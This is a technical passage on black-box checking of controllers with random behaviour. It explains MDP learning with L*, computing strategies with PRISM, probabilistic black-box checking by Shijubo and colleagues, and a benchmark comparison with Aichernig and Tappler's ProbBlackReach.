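Queries take little computation when the controller is tested alone, but the tester may feed it observations that the process can never produce. In the original toy system, the speed cannot jump from 0 to 90 in one step, so an error on that sequence of readings is irrelevant to the loop. The statistical guarantee also does not apply to the loop, because the sequences that occur there may have almost no probability under the sampling distribution.

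If a model of the environment is available, the tester can combine it with an automaton learned from the controller, as in grey-box checking. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) describes a related method that extracts a finite-state controller from the network and verifies it in a POMDP, a model with random transitions in which the controller observes the state only partially. If the controller fails verification, the engineer refines it or, as *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes, generates more training data for the network. The proof applies to the extracted controller, so it is most useful if the engineer deploys that controller instead of the network.

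*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes such extraction because methods that divide the hidden state into ranges scale exponentially with its size. Two ranges for each of 20 numbers give about a million combinations. L* avoids this division because it separates two histories only if the network responds differently after them. The contact-tracing networks had hidden states of at least 100 numbers, yet two-state automata were enough to find violations. Full extraction from the same networks produced automata with up to 328 states, so an accurate model of a recurrent controller may still be too large to learn.

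## Systems with random behaviour

Black-box checking as described so far needs a deterministic system. A system is not deterministic if its sensors are noisy or its policy samples actions, as the Mario Kart driving policy does.

### How randomness misleads the learner

Suppose the controller in the toy system samples its actions. On input a it accelerates by 30 with probability 0.9 and holds the speed with probability 0.1, while input b still resets the speed to 0. The sequence aaa now ends in "over" with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so two runs of it end in different outputs about 40 percent of the time.

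L* cannot record such a contradiction, because each cell of its table holds one output. For example, the query aaa may end in "over", and the query aaaa may then end in "ok" because the controller happened to hold twice. The row for the prefix aa now describes a state in which one more a gives "over" but two more give "ok". No speed behaves like this, since input a never lowers the speed. The row matches no other, so L* adds a state for it. The new state requires more queries, any of which can produce another false row, and nothing limits how many states L* adds.

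Repeating each query and keeping the most frequent output would remove most contradictions, but it would also remove rare faults, such as a server crashing on one message in ten. Fixing the simulator's random seed also makes the loop repeatable, but the tester then tests only one sequence of random events. The automaton may also need separate states for each time step, because the same speed can lead to different outcomes at step 3 and step 4.

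### Markov decision processes and strategies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is an automaton with random transitions. It has a finite set Q of states, a start state, an input alphabet Σ and an output for each state. Its transition function

Δ : Q × Σ → Dist(Q)

assigns to each state and input a probability distribution over next states. In the random toy system, input a leads from speed 30 to speed 60 with probability 0.9 and back to speed 30 with probability 0.1.

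A strategy chooses the next input from the history of the run so far. Once the strategy is fixed, only chance remains, and every requirement has a definite probability of being violated. The tester's task is therefore to find the strategy s that maximizes

P(M violates φ when s chooses the inputs).

This maximum is 0 or 1 for a deterministic system, and 1 means that a witness exists. If the system is random, an engineer also has to decide what probability is acceptable.

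A strategy can do better than any fixed input sequence because it reacts to what happens. For example, suppose the tester has five inputs and the requirement is that once the speed reaches 80, it stays there for at least two steps. The best fixed sequences, such as aaabb, succeed only if the controller accelerates three times in a row, which has probability 0.729. A strategy that repeats a until the speed reaches 90 and then plays b immediately still succeeds if the controller holds once, which raises the probability to 0.948.

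If the MDP is known, a model checker can compute the best strategy without running the system, by working backwards from the last step. When the speed has just reached 90 and at least one input is left, b is certain to complete the violation. The table gives the highest achievable probability of a violation in the other cases.

| Inputs left | Speed 0 | Speed 30 | Speed 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
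| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.972 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.948 | 0.996 | 0.9999 |

Each entry comes from the row above it. At speed 30 with four inputs left, for example, input a gives 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.972.

### Probabilistic black-box checking

Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga combined MDP learning with this kind of model checking in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*. Their procedure maximizes the probability that a formula holds, so a tester enters a description of the violation, such as ◇[0,17) crash (a crash in one of the first 17 steps). It repeats these steps:

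1. Learn an MDP from runs of the system.
2. Compute the best strategy for the learned MDP, and its probability of success there, with the probabilistic model checker PRISM.
3. Run the strategy on the real system many times and count the successes.
4. Use a statistical test to compare the success rate with the predicted probability. If they differ, look for a run that shows where the learned MDP is wrong, and return to step 1 with it.
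5. If they do not differ, or no such run turns up, compare the system and the MDP on random inputs. A difference leads back to step 1. Otherwise, report the strategy and its probability.

The learner in step 1 is an extension of L* from *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2019). Its table stores counts instead of single outputs, so it can use runs that contradict each other. After the history "speed 0, input a, speed 30", the cell for input a might record speed 60 in 27 runs and speed 30 in 3. The learner treats two histories as the same state unless their output frequencies differ by more than the Hoeffding bound, a standard limit on the difference that chance would explain.

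In step 3, the strategy chooses inputs by the current state, but the tester sees only outputs. The tool therefore follows each run in the learned MDP and applies the strategy to the state reached there. This works only if the current state, the input and the output together determine the next state. Shijubo and colleagues call an MDP with this property deterministic, although its transitions are random.

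The number of runs determines the precision of the estimate. To keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the tester needs

N = ⌈(ln 2 − ln δ) / (2ε²)⌉

runs. The experiments used 5,000, which keeps the error below about 0.019 with 95 percent confidence. At five seconds per run, one comparison would take almost seven hours, whereas deterministic black-box checking can reject a spurious witness after a single run.

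Suppose the learned MDP of the toy system predicts a success probability of 0.90, and the strategy succeeds in 4,738 of 5,000 real runs, or 94.8 percent. A rate measured over that many runs typically varies by about 0.3 percentage points by chance, so a t-test rejects the prediction. If the prediction were 0.95, the gap could easily be due to chance, and the tool would go on to random inputs.

After a rejection, the tool searches the recorded runs, from shortest to longest, for a point where the frequency of the next output differs too much from the learned probability. If the same beginning has occurred n times, the permitted difference is √((ln 2 − ln δ)/(2n)). With δ = 0.025, that is 0.15 after 100 occurrences and 0.05 after 1,000, so the tool can detect smaller errors after more common beginnings.

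The tool may stop before completing all 5,000 runs. It adds each run to the learner's data and returns to learning as soon as one is impossible in the current MDP. It also checks the table from time to time and returns to learning if the new counts have made the table inconsistent or left it missing a state.

The learned MDP may still be wrong after agreement in step 4, because that step checks only one strategy. A better strategy may lead through a part of the system that the learner has modelled incorrectly or never observed. Step 5 therefore draws inputs uniformly and gradually lengthens the sequences when they reveal nothing.

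### The convergence theorem

Shijubo and colleagues prove that the learned MDPs converge, with probability 1, to one that is equivalent to the system. The strategies then converge to the best one. The theorem has these conditions:

- The system behaves like an MDP with finitely many states.
- That MDP is deterministic in the sense above.
- The tester can reset the system to its start state.
- The random tests are fair, which means that they keep trying every path that visits no state twice, infinitely often in an endless run. Uniform random inputs meet this condition.

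The learning algorithm already had such a guarantee. The new proof has to rule out an endless repetition of steps 1 to 4, in which every run follows the current strategy and the fair tests never take place. Once there is enough data, the learner's comparisons are correct and no learned MDP has more states than the system. Each run that exposes an error adds a state with probability at least (1 − δ)². This can happen only finitely often, so the procedure keeps returning to the fair tests.

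The theorem does not bound how long learning takes. After any finite time, the learned MDP may still lack the state in which the worst failure occurs, and the tool cannot detect this. A low reported probability is therefore weak evidence of safety, whereas a high one is much stronger evidence of danger and does not depend on the conditions about states. If a strategy has succeeded in 94.8 percent of 5,000 real runs, the system's maximum probability is very probably at least 92.9 percent, however inaccurate the learned MDP is. The tester should confirm the best-scoring strategy with fresh runs, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

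### Comparison with Aichernig and Tappler's method

Bernhard Aichernig and Martin Tappler had already developed a method for random systems, inspired by black-box checking, with a tool called ProbBlackReach. It also learns an MDP and uses PRISM to compute a strategy, but it learns passively, from whatever runs it receives. The first runs use random inputs. Later runs mostly follow the best strategy found so far, with a smaller share of random inputs each round. The method handles only reachability, meaning that some event occurs within a given number of steps.

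A search that follows the best known strategy finds improvements quickly, but if its early runs miss a good route, the strategy avoids that route and later runs supply little data about it. The active learner instead chooses runs that fill gaps in its table, whether or not they look promising.

The comparison used models for which PRISM could compute the true maximum probability. In the slot machine, a player spins three reels and tries to win the prize for three bars. A second version shows only the reels with bars. Two models represent servers that crash at random, one for MQTT, a messaging protocol for connected devices, and one for TCP. In the grid worlds, a robot that sometimes slips must reach a goal. In the last model, two processes must reach agreement. Each method ran 20 times on each task. The table gives mean probabilities for the longest time limit tested on each system. The column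 "no strategy test" gives results for probabilistic black-box checking without steps 3 and 4.

| System (states) | True maximum | Probabilistic black-box checking | No strategy test | ProbBlackReach | Steps on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine (471) | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.030 | 0.480 | 15 million |
| Slot machine, fewer outputs (471) | 0.510 | 0.509 | 0.484 | 0.448 | 7 million |
| MQTT server (62) | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 3 million |
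| TCP server (156) | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0.019 | 0.771 | 1.2 million |
| Small grid world (35) | 0.618 | 0.617 | 0.616 | 0.569 | 4 million |
| Large grid world (72) | 0.671 | 0.672 | 0.100 | 0.068 | 1.5 million |
| Two-process agreement (272) | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.113 | 0.218 | 4 million |

On each of the 24 tasks, the mean for probabilistic black-box checking was above 97.5 percent of the true maximum. ProbBlackReach fell below that level on 12 tasks according to the published figures, although the paper's text gives 11. The gap was widest in the large grid world, where ProbBlackReach had a mean of 0.068, a standard deviation of 0.170 and a worst run of 0. These results suggest that most runs found almost no way to reach the goal.

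The two methods are about equal on the MQTT and TCP servers, where ProbBlackReach's results also varied less on most tasks. Shijubo and colleagues describe these servers as benchmarks for testing and the others as benchmarks for designing a controller. Mathematically, testing and controller design are both searches for the best strategy. But the newer method has its clear advantage on tasks that need a long, well-chosen series of inputs, so a tester who only wants to provoke a random crash may gain nothing from it. ProbBlackReach also often finds a fairly good strategy sooner.

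The strategy test makes a large difference on some systems and almost none on others. Without it, the tool relies on random inputs to find errors in the learned MDP. That is enough for the MQTT server and the small grid world, but on the TCP server the mean falls from 0.768 to 0.019. As in deterministic black-box checking, most of the benefit seems to come from using the requirement to choose which parts of the model to correct.

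Showing fewer outputs on the slot machine made learning easier. The learned MDPs had about 50 states instead of 160, because the reduced outputs no longer distinguish reel positions that behave alike. But ProbBlackReach did worse with fewer outputs, probably because its runs were too similar to separate states that look the same but behave differently.

Shijubo and colleagues also varied the number of runs per comparison, from 2,500 to 10,000, and the thresholds of the statistical tests. They conclude that the choice of these settings matters little. For the MQTT server and the slot machine with fewer outputs, however, the reported means agree to three digits in all eight other settings. Separate random experiments would hardly ever produce such agreement, so only the results for the remaining systems support the conclusion.

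### What a neural policy would require

All these systems are finite models with 2 to 12 inputs, and none contains a neural network, yet they still needed between 1.2 and 15 million steps. In a driving simulator that runs in real time with a step every 0.1 seconds, that many steps would take 33 hours to 17 days. In another experiment, on random grid worlds, the tool needed about 3.5 hours for 196 states. The time grew roughly as the number of states to the power 3.38, so doubling the number of states makes the run about ten times as long. If the trend continued, 1,000 states would take about a month.

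The condition that outputs identify the next state may be a greater obstacle than the time. If the random toy system outputs only "ok" and "over", input a leads from speed 0 to either 0 or 30, and both give "ok", so the theorem no longer covers the system as described. Output mappers that use only the thresholds in the requirement being checked routinely cause this problem. Reporting the speed itself solves it in the toy system, but a real loop with continuous noise has infinitely many possible speeds, and dividing them into finer ranges means more states to learn. FalCAuN, the tool in the insulin-pump study, avoids the issue by learning Mealy machines, but this requires a deterministic loop.

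*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) describes how to use learned MDPs in reinforcement learning to shield an agent from unsafe actions. The MDP captures only features relevant to safety, which keeps it smaller than a model of the whole environment. The aim is to improve the agent's learning, whereas a tester would search the same kind of model for the conditions under which a trained policy is most likely to fail. Shijubo and colleagues leave larger and more practical case studies of their own method to future work.
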